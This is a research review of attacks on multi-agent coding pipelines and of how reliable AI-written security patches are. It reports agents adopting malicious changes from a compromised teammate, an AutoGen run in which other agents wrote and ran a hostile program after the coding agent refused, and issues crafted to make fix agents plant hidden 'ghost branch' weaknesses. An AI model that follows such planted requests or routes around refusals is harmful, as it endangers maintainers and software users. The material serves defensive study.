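An instruction has to reach the next agent before that agent can act on it. *AECP* (2026) measures the two steps separately in a team of coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6. One compromised agent tried to pass a malicious code change to its teammates as a compatibility requirement. The instruction reached a teammate in 19 of 20 cases, and a teammate adopted the change in 8. The chance of adoption once the instruction had arrived was therefore 8 in 19, or 42%, and 0.95 × 0.42 gives the overall 40%. (When the researchers removed the channel for free-form messages, nothing got through, but they didn't test instructions hidden in shared code.)

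The same calculation works for longer chains. Suppose a visitor plants an instruction in an error message from the upload library. Assume that the diagnosing agent passes it on with a probability of 0.8, that the fix agent then acts on it with a probability of 0.7, and that the review agent approves the result with a probability of 0.9. The attack reaches the end with a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504,

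or about half the time. By this arithmetic, an extra agent can only lower an attack's chances, because no pass rate exceeds 1. Chains can still be more dangerous than single agents because the extra agent may change the other numbers. If the fix agent would follow the visitor's raw text only 10% of the time but follows the diagnosing agent's version 70% of the time, the longer chain is about five times as easy to attack.

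Multiplying the agents' rates is correct only if each rate is measured on attacks that have already passed the earlier steps. It can give the wrong answer when a tester measures each agent separately. Suppose the tester gives three agents the same 100 attacks, and they let through 80, 70 and 90 of them. Multiplying gives an estimate of about 50, which assumes that the agents' successes and failures are unrelated. If the agents tend to miss the same attacks, all 70 that pass the strictest agent may pass the others too. If each agent blocks different attacks, they block 60 between them and only 40 get through.

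Agents that run on similar models are likely to share weaknesses. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a small study, found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work well on others. The text produced at one step can also affect what happens at the next. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the planted line reached the summary however long the conversation was, but whether the agent obeyed it depended partly on how prominently the summary presented it.

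Multiplying the pass rates along a single path will also underestimate the risk, because a refusal doesn't end the attack when other agents can retry the task. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a hostile program, so the file-reading agent wrote one and the code-running agent ran it.

### When another agent stops the attack

In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) tested whether later agents would catch hostile code. They inserted a password-stealing function directly into the coding agent's output, either once or after every response, so they didn't have to persuade any agent to write it. The agents solved 164 short Python problems, and an attack counted as successful if the function was still in the final code.

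| Agents | GPT-4.1-mini, inserted once | GPT-4.1-mini, every time | Mistral 7B, inserted once | Mistral 7B, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coder and tester | 92.5% | 100% | 27.4% | 100% |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.4% | 6.7% | 21.5% | 95.1% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the reviewer stopped nearly all the attacks, although its instructions were to check for correctness and didn't mention security. The tester offered little protection because the hostile function didn't make the tests fail. Mistral's attack success rate was low with a tester and one insertion, probably because its code often failed the tests and the function could disappear in the rewrite, not because it detected the attack. With the reviewer, GPT-4.1-mini needed about 850 to 1,150 model calls under attack, compared with 350 for the coder and tester.

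Bowers and colleagues then replaced the general reviewer with a security agent that checked only the final code. With GPT-4.1-mini, this agent caught every plain copy of the function and rarely objected to harmless code. But the attacker could target the security agent through comments in the code. A comment that mixed correctly and wrongly labelled examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 72%.

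*GitInject* (2026) found a similar limit in live CI/CD workflows. Restricting a review agent to giving advice prevented automatic merges but didn't make its reviews trustworthy, which is a problem when a fix agent acts on them.

The position of a check in the pipeline also matters. *Shadows in the Code* (2025) placed malicious agents at different stages in three software development frameworks. The agents generally did the most harm in coding or testing and the least in design. A review before the fix agent's last edit gives little protection against that edit.

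Even without a designated reviewer, an attack may not spread. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat succeeded in at most 40% of trials. In one case, an agent revealed the secret but the other two didn't repeat it.

### From test frameworks to products

In AutoGen and Crew AI, the orchestrator can call any available agent and try another route after a refusal. The handoffs from Sentry to Cursor and from Cognition's Devin Review to Devin follow a set order, so a false error message is less likely to bring in an extra agent. Most commercial chains also end in a pull request, though their agents may run commands before that. However, hostile code is harder for reviewers to spot among the many files of a real project than in a short Python exercise.

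GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 also date from 2024, so attack success rates measured on them are poor estimates for products sold in 2026. The closest match is *CARI*'s test of Codex and Claude Code with their default settings. Attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same models ran in a bare research program, attacks succeeded 84.7% and 98.0% of the time. Both products blocked every attempt to change file permissions or add a login key, but when the researchers reworded these requests as routine diagnosis, 33–47% succeeded.

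Those rates apply to text that arrived as an error message during a repair. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary injections in emails, files and web pages succeeded in 23.3% of cases on Codex and 16.7% on Claude Code. The two studies used different attacks, so the difference in rates doesn't isolate the effect of error messages, but it is in the same direction as in the controlled comparison.

Fu and colleagues expect their attack to work beyond the to-do-list application but don't claim the rates would stay the same. Tests with malicious bug reports use more realistic code, but they involve a single fix agent and no handoff. None of the experiments described here ran a complete commercial chain, such as Seer diagnosing an error and Cursor's agent repairing it, so they don't measure how often hostile instructions pass from a visitor's text into the diagnosis.

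## Experiments with malicious bug reports

An attacker can request a harmful change directly in a bug report, because a fix agent's job is to do what bug reports say. In the experiments described so far, attackers had to disguise their text as something else, such as an error message or a teammate's requirement. If the upload library's fix agent works from issues, an outsider can describe a real bug, add a plausible requirement that weakens the code, and wait for the agent to write a patch that fixes the bug and introduces the weakness.

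Other attacks take over the agent's tools, for example to steal a secret while the agent is running. In this attack, the agent might edit only the files it is supposed to edit, and the harm comes later, when someone exploits the weakness in the released software. The outsider also never has to submit code. A stranger's pull request would probably be reviewed carefully, but this one comes from the project's own agent.

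### How a patch can pass every test and still be insecure

Suppose the upload library rejects any file name that contains a space. An outsider reports the bug accurately, then adds that names from an old import tool all begin with a certain marker and must be saved unchanged, or customers will lose their files. In outline, the fix agent's patch might look like this:

```
accept names that contain spaces
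if the name begins with the import marker:
    save the file under that name
otherwise:
    check that the name stays inside the upload folder
    save the file under that name
```

The tests use a name with a space, an ordinary name and an unsafe name. The library saves the first two and rejects the third, so every test passes. But none of these names starts with the marker, so all three take the "otherwise" path. A visitor who knows the marker can put it at the front of an unsafe name to skip the check.

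The existing tests don't cover the marker, because this patch introduced it. A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran during testing, would show that the marked path never ran. If the agent adds its own test, it will probably confirm that marked names are saved unchanged, as the issue requested. Moving the folder check above the "if" would fix the flaw, because every name would then go through the check.

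Passing functional tests is weak evidence of security even without an attacker. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), one coding agent passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks but the security tests on only 28%.

### Fifty-one reports for SWE-agent

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested SWE-agent, an open-source agent for fixing bugs, running on Claude Sonnet 4. They had a small open-weight model write 51 bug reports for private copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. They told the model to sound like a slightly annoyed developer in a hurry. Most of the reports didn't describe a real bug.

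SWE-agent produced a patch for every issue. Two security experts then reviewed the patches and judged that 46 of them (90.2%) did what the attacker wanted.

| What the issue tried to achieve | Issues | Attacker's goal met | Test suite failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Add code that attacks the CI/CD pipeline | 10 | 10 | 0 |
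| Waste effort on a realistic but pointless change | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Get the agent to do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 12 |

The paper's text gives the last group as "5 of 8", which would bring the total to 54. However, its results table lists five issues, and the table's figures sum correctly.

The 90.2% success rate includes 13 patches that only wasted time or computing power. One unrelated task was to add a file with the digits of pi written out in English. Without the two time-wasting groups, the attacks succeeded in 33 of 38 cases, or 87%.

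A patch could also count as a success if it broke the project's tests. Among the 38 issues that threatened security, 11 patches failed the test suite. Even if all 11 were harmful, that leaves 22 harmful patches that didn't fail, or 58% of the 38.

The tests were most useful against attempts to undo a security fix, probably because some projects had added a test along with the fix. In one case, an issue claimed that a recent security check in Django was rejecting legitimate web pages and suggested removing it. SWE-agent removed the check. GitHub's CodeQL raised no alert, and Copilot's review described part of the deleted check as "now-unused".

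### SWExploit and the hidden branch

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) call a path like the marked one in the upload library example a "ghost branch". Their attack, SWExploit, starts with a real issue from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from Python projects with tests that check whether a patch fixes them. It keeps the bug description and adds a false error trace, a false requirement and misleading steps for reproducing the problem. A language model blends these into the original text, then revises the issue up to ten times based on whether the agent's patch contained the planted function and called it from the existing code.

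The researchers tested three agents (SWE-agent, its lightweight version mini-SWE-agent, and ExpeRepair) with up to five models from Anthropic and Google, in 12 combinations. In the main tests, they tried to plant a weakness that lets an attacker run commands. They counted a patch as vulnerable if a scanner recognised the weakness and other code called the function containing it.

Among the patches that fixed the original bug, 71–91% were also vulnerable. With three competing attack methods, the share never exceeded 20%. The researchers also tried to trigger the weakness with harmless commands, and succeeded on 10–73% of the correct patches. They consider these rates a minimum because they tried only a few inputs.

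The 91% comes from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. In that combination, the attack therefore produced a correct but vulnerable patch for

0.11 × 0.91 = 0.10,

or about 10% of the issues. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had a slightly lower rate among correct patches, 87%, but it fixed 45% of the bugs, so the attack succeeded on about 39% of the issues. The average over all 12 combinations is about 24%. For an attacker who needs a patch that passes the tests, a more capable agent can be the better target.

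The added text usually did little to reduce the share of bugs fixed. With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent fixed 48% of the bugs with or without the attack, but SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 26% to 16%. Issues written to attack one model also tended to work on others, so an attacker may not need to know which model a project uses.

### SWEADV and its 750 issues

SWExploit adapts its wording to each agent. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead built SWEADV, a fixed collection that anyone can use to test any agent. Two of them had also worked on SWExploit.

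They took 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real Python bugs, and wrote five hostile versions of each report, for a total of 750. Each version asked for a different weakness:

- running commands supplied by an attacker
- loading saved data in an unsafe way
- writing files outside the intended folder
- allowing a small input to tie up the program
- protecting sensitive values with an outdated method of scrambling them

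Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the issues. The researchers tried each one on an agent that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it only if the resulting patch contained the weakness and connected it to the repaired code. Otherwise, Gemini tried again. The final tests used the mini-SWE-agent framework with three other models.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Added the weakness | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
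| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The average rate for doing both was 51.7%. To confirm that a weakness worked, the researchers ran the patched code in a container with a harmless trigger. Outdated cryptography was the easiest weakness to plant in MiniMax's patches, with a success rate of 64%, perhaps because it takes only a short helper function. Planting code that writes outside the intended folder succeeded in 44.7% of attempts with MiniMax and 40% with DeepSeek.

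GPT-5-Mini fixed 55.3% of the bugs when given the original reports, and a higher share when given the hostile ones. The researchers think the extra implementation detail in the hostile reports may have helped. A maintainer who judges reports by how precise and useful they look could therefore be more inclined to pass a hostile one to the agent.

Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which produced correct but vulnerable patches in 85.4% of cases. They suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The test can't show that, because it used only the 206 issues that had already led all three other models to add the weakness. Opus failed on about 176 of them, so its failure rate across all 750 issues is at least 23%, but its rate on the untested issues is unknown.

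### Why the rates cannot be ranked

SWExploit's reported percentage is close to Przymus and colleagues' and much higher than SWEADV's, but the percentages measure different things, so they don't show which attack is more effective.

| Study | What counts as a success | Percentage of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | The patch does what the attacker wanted, even if tests fail | All issues | 90.2% |
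| Chen and colleagues | The patch fixes the bug and contains a connected weakness | Patches that fix the bug | 71–91% |
| Trad and colleagues | The patch fixes the bug and contains a connected weakness | All issues | 48.5–54.0% |

Most of the difference between the SWEADV and SWExploit results disappears when both are calculated as a share of correct patches. With GPT-5-Mini, for example, 63.5% of all SWEADV issues led to a correct patch and 52.5% led to a correct but vulnerable one, so 83% of the correct patches were vulnerable. The equivalent figures for MiniMax and DeepSeek are 74% and 76%, and all three fall within SWExploit's range. As a share of all issues, however, SWExploit's rates are only 8–39%, well below SWEADV's.

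How a study defines success can affect its results even more. Chen and colleagues adapted the method from an earlier version of Przymus and colleagues' study for one of their three competing attacks. It produced a vulnerable patch in at most 7% of cases, compared with about 90% in the original study. The adapted attack often led agents to write an insecure function, but nothing in the program called it, so Chen and colleagues counted it as dead code. They also changed the task by starting from real bugs.

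SWExploit had similar results when Trad and colleagues reran it on their three models. It succeeded on 18.8–26.4% of issues, even though the agents fixed about 95% of the bugs. The original text was available for only one of the five weaknesses, so the researchers reconstructed the rest. They also didn't repeat the revisions that had adapted each issue to a particular agent.

The attackers also prepared differently. Przymus and colleagues kept every report their system produced, while the SWEADV issues had already worked on one model. SWEADV's 51.7% is therefore an estimate of the success rate for an attacker who can first test reports on a private copy of the project. This is realistic for open-source software, but the figure doesn't measure how often a first draft succeeds.

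### Catching the report or the patch

A project can screen an issue before the fix agent sees it, or inspect the patch afterwards. Przymus and colleagues first tried general-purpose filters. Meta's LlamaGuard, which looks for harmful requests, caught none of the 51 issues, and IBM's Granite Guardian caught five. The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a short instruction to look for anything suspicious, flagged 24 (47%).

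Chen and colleagues similarly found that a filter for harmful language was no better than chance at telling SWExploit issues from ordinary ones, because the wording is polite and technical and the danger lies in what the code will do. A filter for unnatural text did worse than chance because a language model had smoothed the wording of the hostile issues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, correctly classified 60–71% of examples in a set split equally between hostile and ordinary ones.

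Having a model rephrase the issue before the agent reads it barely helped. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack's success rate among correct patches fell from 80% to 76%. This matters for agent chains, where a first agent often rewrites a report for the second. The rewrite preserves what the report asks for, including the harmful request.

Inspecting the patches was only partly effective. CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches in the study by Przymus and colleagues. Copilot's review mentioned security on 30 of them (59%), but only one of those warnings was in its main comments. The rest were attached to individual files or hidden as low-confidence comments. A person would have had to read these warnings and reject the patch. Together, o4-mini and Copilot flagged 35 of the 51 attacks.

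Trad and colleagues tested four models as judges of the SWEADV issues. With a plain question, the models averaged 44.5% accuracy. With a list of warning signs, such as invented functions or weakened checks, they averaged 62.3%. On patches, two static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, averaged 39.4%, and the models averaged 55.4%. When the models saw the issue, the patch and the tools' findings together, they averaged 65.9%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%.

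The researchers then examined 600 attacks that the combined check had missed. In 359 of them, the judge had accepted the weakness as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of bad intent. Attackers have no reason to state their intent, so a judge would do better to check whether the reported bug requires each security-related change in the patch.

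### What 62% accuracy means

Accuracy is the percentage of all cases, hostile and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends heavily on the proportion of each. The SWEADV paper doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate, but its scores are consistent with a test set of the 750 hostile issues and the 150 originals. On such a set, a detector that flagged every issue would be 83% accurate but useless for telling hostile issues from harmless ones.

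The published scores make it possible to estimate what the judges did. The paper also gives an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Together, the two scores imply that the average judge caught about 413 of the 750 hostile issues (55%) and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 150 originals (2%). Its accuracy was therefore

(413 + 147) ÷ 900 = 62%.

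Nearly all the errors were missed attacks. The same calculation suggests the models judging patches caught about 45% of the attacks. Trad and colleagues describe 55.4% accuracy as only slightly better than a coin toss, but a coin toss would also reject half the honest patches.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be a problem at scale. Suppose a hosting company screens 100,000 issues and ten are hostile. The filter would catch five or six of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would read more than 350 harmless reports for each attack found. A single project with 20 new issues a month would see a false alarm about every two and a half months. That is a small burden if a maintainer only has to read the flagged issue before the fix agent starts. False alarms do more harm if the system rejects flagged reports, because the project may miss a genuine bug.

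Przymus and colleagues tested for false alarms on 100 real issues from the Requests project. In its best configuration, o4-mini flagged three. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 34 but had caught only 12 of the 51 attacks, so it was more likely to flag a genuine report than a malicious one. When it had to answer in a fixed format, it raised only two false alarms and still caught ten attacks.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents can read but people can't see. After they removed text copied from project templates, their models still labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had labelled as something else, for a total of 43, or one in every 3.3 million items searched.

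These figures don't show how common malicious bug reports are, because the search covered only hidden text and the attacks in the three experiments used visible text. One of the 43 does resemble a malicious bug report, though. A Discord game bot passed its users' feature requests to a coding agent as GitHub issues, and one request for a new command included a secret bonus for the person who asked.

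Malicious bug reports cost much less to write than to process. Przymus and colleagues paid about $0.0003 to write one, $0.003 to screen it with o4-mini, and $0.87 to have SWE-agent work on it. These figures exclude maintainers' time.

### From the benchmark to a real merge

Trad and colleagues conclude that autonomous fix agents cannot yet be trusted in production. Their experiment ends when a patch passes the tests, but a real project may have several barriers before and after that point.

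By default, Claude Code Action and codex-action don't let strangers start them, so a maintainer would usually have to assign or label a malicious issue before the agent acts on it. This helps only if the maintainer notices the problem. A developer and a security specialist who read the issues in Przymus and colleagues' study found them plausible at first glance. After a closer look, they thought a person would stop most of them, but the requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise as malicious.

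Limiting the agent's access can protect secrets from the patches that attack a CI/CD pipeline, since those attacks depend on poor isolation. Projects can also stop the agent from editing their workflows. But neither measure keeps the ghost branch out of the upload code, which the agent has to edit to fix the bug.

To succeed, an attacker must also be able to use the weakness after the software is released. In SWEADV, the planted code reads its trigger from environment variables, which are settings on the computer running the program. The researchers set these themselves in their tests, but a website visitor normally can't, so an attacker would often need some other access first. SWExploit's trigger is text passed to a function, which is closer to what a visitor controls, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a visitor's text would reach that function in a running application. Both studies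 are therefore better evidence that agents will write insecure code on request than that outsiders could break into the resulting software.

The largest omission from the experiments is the maintainer who decides whether to merge. Chen and colleagues assume that the project either merges automatically when tests pass or has a careless reviewer. They defend this assumption partly by citing patch size. Patches in their data average 764 lines, but the longest has 19,702, and a few that long could raise the average considerably. The ghost branch in the upload library would be only a few lines in a short patch. A reviewer could find it, but might still accept it because the issue gives a reason for it.

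The amount of attention a patch gets varies in practice. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from Copilot averaged 3.6 human reviews, while those from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first one. Neither figure measures whether the reviewers would have caught a planted weakness.

The conclusion is sound for a project that lets strangers' issues start the agent and merges whatever passes the tests. If a person reviews each patch, SWEADV's 51.7% is how often hostile issues produce a bad patch for that person to review. If reviewers missed one in five of those patches, about 10% of the hostile issues would end in a merge. The one-in-five figure is illustrative, because none of the three studies tested the patches on maintainers doing their normal work. If a review agent approves the patches instead, the closest available estimate of the miss rate comes from SWEADV's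 judges, which missed more than half of the attacks.

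## Experiments on ordinary fixes and the checks on them

An honest bug report can also lead to an insecure patch if the fix agent misreads the flaw, repairs only part of it, or breaks nearby code. Experiments on ordinary fixes measure how often this happens and how often the usual checks detect it.

### The FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password launched a research unit with the study *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the developer toolkit Spring AI, and Google's Gemini CLI. The vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in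 training. Each official fix touched several files, functions or paths through the code.

The models worked in three ways. They wrote a patch in a single attempt, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which varied in style, detail and accuracy. With 20 attempts at each combination, each model produced

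3 × 9 × 20 = 540

patches per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480 from both models. The researchers then excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the application's behavior. The first two rates below come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the rest come from TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

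| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw at least partly open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

About 54% of the patches therefore left the software vulnerable in some way. Success varied considerably among the six flaws, so the average is a poor predictor of any single repair. 1Password's summary also combines results from the three ways of working, so it doesn't show how much the validator helped.

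The failures fall into three types, which the upload library can illustrate. Suppose visitors can upload files through a web form or inside an archive, and both routes handle file names in the same unsafe way. A patch might add a check to the form, where the bug was reported, but leave the archive route open. Models in the study often made this mistake because they focused on the path the sample exploit used.

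A patch might also block the reported file name without fixing the cause. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates it as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the input when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. Such a patch stops the sample exploit, but another input may still get through. More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw were fragile in this way, and 1Password says only 17% of all patches were robust fixes.

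The third type changes how the application behaves. A patch to the upload library could close both routes but also reject harmless file names that customers use every day. The patch would be secure, but the maintainers would have to undo part of it.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

In an agent chain, the fix agent often starts from another agent's diagnosis, so results on how guidance affects fixes are especially relevant. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. These rates seem to include patches that changed other behaviour. According to 1Password, correct guidance raised the success rate only to 31% under the strict definition.

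The models often followed wrong guidance even when the evidence they had gathered themselves contradicted it. A confident but mistaken diagnosis from Seer could therefore do more harm than no diagnosis at all. Underhill's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the diagnosing agent has to be. If it is right with probability *q*, the expected fix rate is

0.650*q* + 0.152(1 − *q*),

which exceeds 0.504 only when *q* is greater than about 0.71. On these numbers, an agent whose diagnoses are right less than 71% of the time makes the fix agent worse. The threshold would be different for easier bugs, or if the diagnosis also passed on useful evidence such as logs.

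Underhill reports that more detailed prompts also helped, raising the fix rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

### How reliable the grades are

GPT-5.5 and Claude also graded the patches. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other model's, and the researchers averaged the results. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

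flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, draws attention to weaknesses that the researchers had reported in their own paper. The automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. Agreement may have been better overall if people mostly read the disputed patches, but the figure still leaves a lot of doubt about a result of 26%.

The clearest grading failure involves the Linux vulnerability known as Copy Fail. The maintainers' fix contained a counting error, which they corrected in the next commit, but the graders used the uncorrected fix as their reference answer. The researchers compared the code directly and found the same error in 248 of 783 AI patches. The graders had caught it in only 24 of those. If the other 224 patches also counted as adding a vulnerability, the study's overall rate of new vulnerabilities would rise from 4.5% to about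 8%.

The graders also accepted many Chrome patches that moved the flaw to another part of the code. Both errors made the models look better than they were, though the graders may have wrongly rejected patches in other cases.

The paper also lacks a human baseline. The Linux maintainers' first fix would have failed the strict definition, so the 26% figure doesn't show that models are worse than people at these repairs. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. She also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading. Neither critic is fully independent, since Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and the paper criticises patches from a project in which that firm took part.

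1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints, including default settings and cost limits, may have reduced the models' performance. The researchers also chose the six vulnerabilities for their difficulty, so the results don't apply directly to a routine CodeQL alert. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study didn't test newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

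The three failure types are better supported than the exact rates, because anyone can see them in the patches 1Password has published. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), an independent study, found similar problems in 319 model-written patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java projects. Of those patches, 51.4% used a fundamentally wrong repair strategy, while only 13.2% failed to compile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for preserving the program's functions but 0.251 for fixing the vulnerability. No patch succeeded for input validation flaws, the category that includes the upload library's missing check.

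### Successful repairs in DARPA's competition

Results from the AI Cyber Challenge look much better. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition. Teams had to build fully autonomous systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects, as the academic review *SoK* (2026) explains. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency.

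The published success rates differ because the sources divide by different totals. DARPA says that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 80% of the 54 found and 68% of the 63 challenges ARPA-H lists. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, which gives a rate of 61%. It also reports an average time to patch of 45 minutes and a cost of about $152 per successful task.

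The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C projects and 12 in Java. They produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. Three of the patches came without a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates the flaw.

One reason the competition's rates are higher than FLAWED's is that they combine the work of every team. A flaw counts as patched if any system patched it, whereas FLAWED reports the average for single attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 26% chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is

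1 − 0.74⁵ = 0.78,

or 78%. The gain would be smaller in practice because attempts at a hard flaw tend to fail together. Someone would also need to identify the good patch among the five, so a project that generates many candidates depends even more on its checks.

Automated checks don't always catch wrong patches. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, later tested coding agents on vulnerability repair and compared the automated results with its own reading of the patches. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that 20–40% of patches passed all automated validation but were wrong. The rate was about 20% even for the best combination of model and agent software. The team found 145 such patches across 34 vulnerabilities. The choice of model generally mattered more than the software around it.

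Team Atlanta's 20% is also a better warning for a maintainer than FLAWED's 54%, because a project with tests would have automatically rejected some of FLAWED's bad patches. The bad patches in Team Atlanta's 20% had already passed automated validation, so a fully automatic chain would merge them.

### New vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes

Most bugs are unrelated to security, but a patch for one can still introduce a vulnerability. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared patches from models and developers for the same issues in SWE-bench. A later revision added GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model.

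The researchers ran CodeQL and two other static analysis tools on the changed files before and after each patch. They kept a file for closer inspection only if at least two tools reported new problems in it. One researcher then read each finding and discarded the false alarms.

| Source of the patches | Issues in the set | Confirmed new vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
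| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Llama introduced about 11 times as many vulnerabilities as the developers did, but these vulnerabilities affected only 0.6% of the issues. On the smaller test set, GPT-5.4 nano and three of the four agents introduced about as many as the developers did, but these counts are too low to rank them.

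OpenHands had by far the most vulnerabilities, but 35 of its 44 came from three issues. For one of these, in the web framework Django, it produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. OpenHands could run commands and create files, though the study can't show whether that freedom caused the problem. For all the tools, vulnerable patches tended to involve broader changes, so a maintainer has good reason to be suspicious of a small bug fix that touches many files.

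The comparison favours the developers in one respect, because their patches had already gone through the projects' normal process and been merged, while the researchers tested the models' patches before anyone had reviewed them. The method also undercounts vulnerabilities from both groups, because it counts only those that at least two tools detected.

Vague reports carried more risk too. Most of the vulnerabilities in Llama's fixes came from bug reports without code examples, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. In another case, the issue was a request for stronger password storage. Instead of using the project's existing strong method, Llama wrote a new one with less protection against guessing.

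The 0.6% and FLAWED's 54% are compatible because they measure different things. Most of FLAWED's failures left an existing vulnerability unfixed, which can't happen when the original bug wasn't a security flaw. The FLAWED figure most comparable to the 0.6% is the 4.5% of patches that added a new vulnerability, though those patches changed code that was already sensitive.

### Repeated revisions

A review-and-fix loop sends the same code through a model several times. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested how repeated revision affects secure code. They asked GPT-4o to improve ten short C and Java programs that static analysis and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. The model revised each program ten times, starting from the previous revision each time, without human intervention.

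The researchers used four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions in total. They checked every version with static analysis and manual review.

| What the prompts asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities at the start of the sequence, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The paper's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities and the paper doesn't clearly state the starting point for the percentage.

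In one database program, for example, the decline happened through versions that each looked like a reasonable improvement. The original kept users' input separate from its database commands. In the second round, GPT-4o simplified the code and removed that separation. By the fourth round, the program was building commands by joining pieces of text, which can let a user's input change the command.

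Requests for better security produced the fewest vulnerabilities. Security improved overall in 27% of those rounds, mostly early ones, but later rounds often offset the gains. GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that didn't work together.

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) is more favourable to short loops. Five models reviewed and corrected their own code for three rounds, and the share of secure outputs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. The models' initial code was often insecure, so they had more to fix than GPT-4o did.

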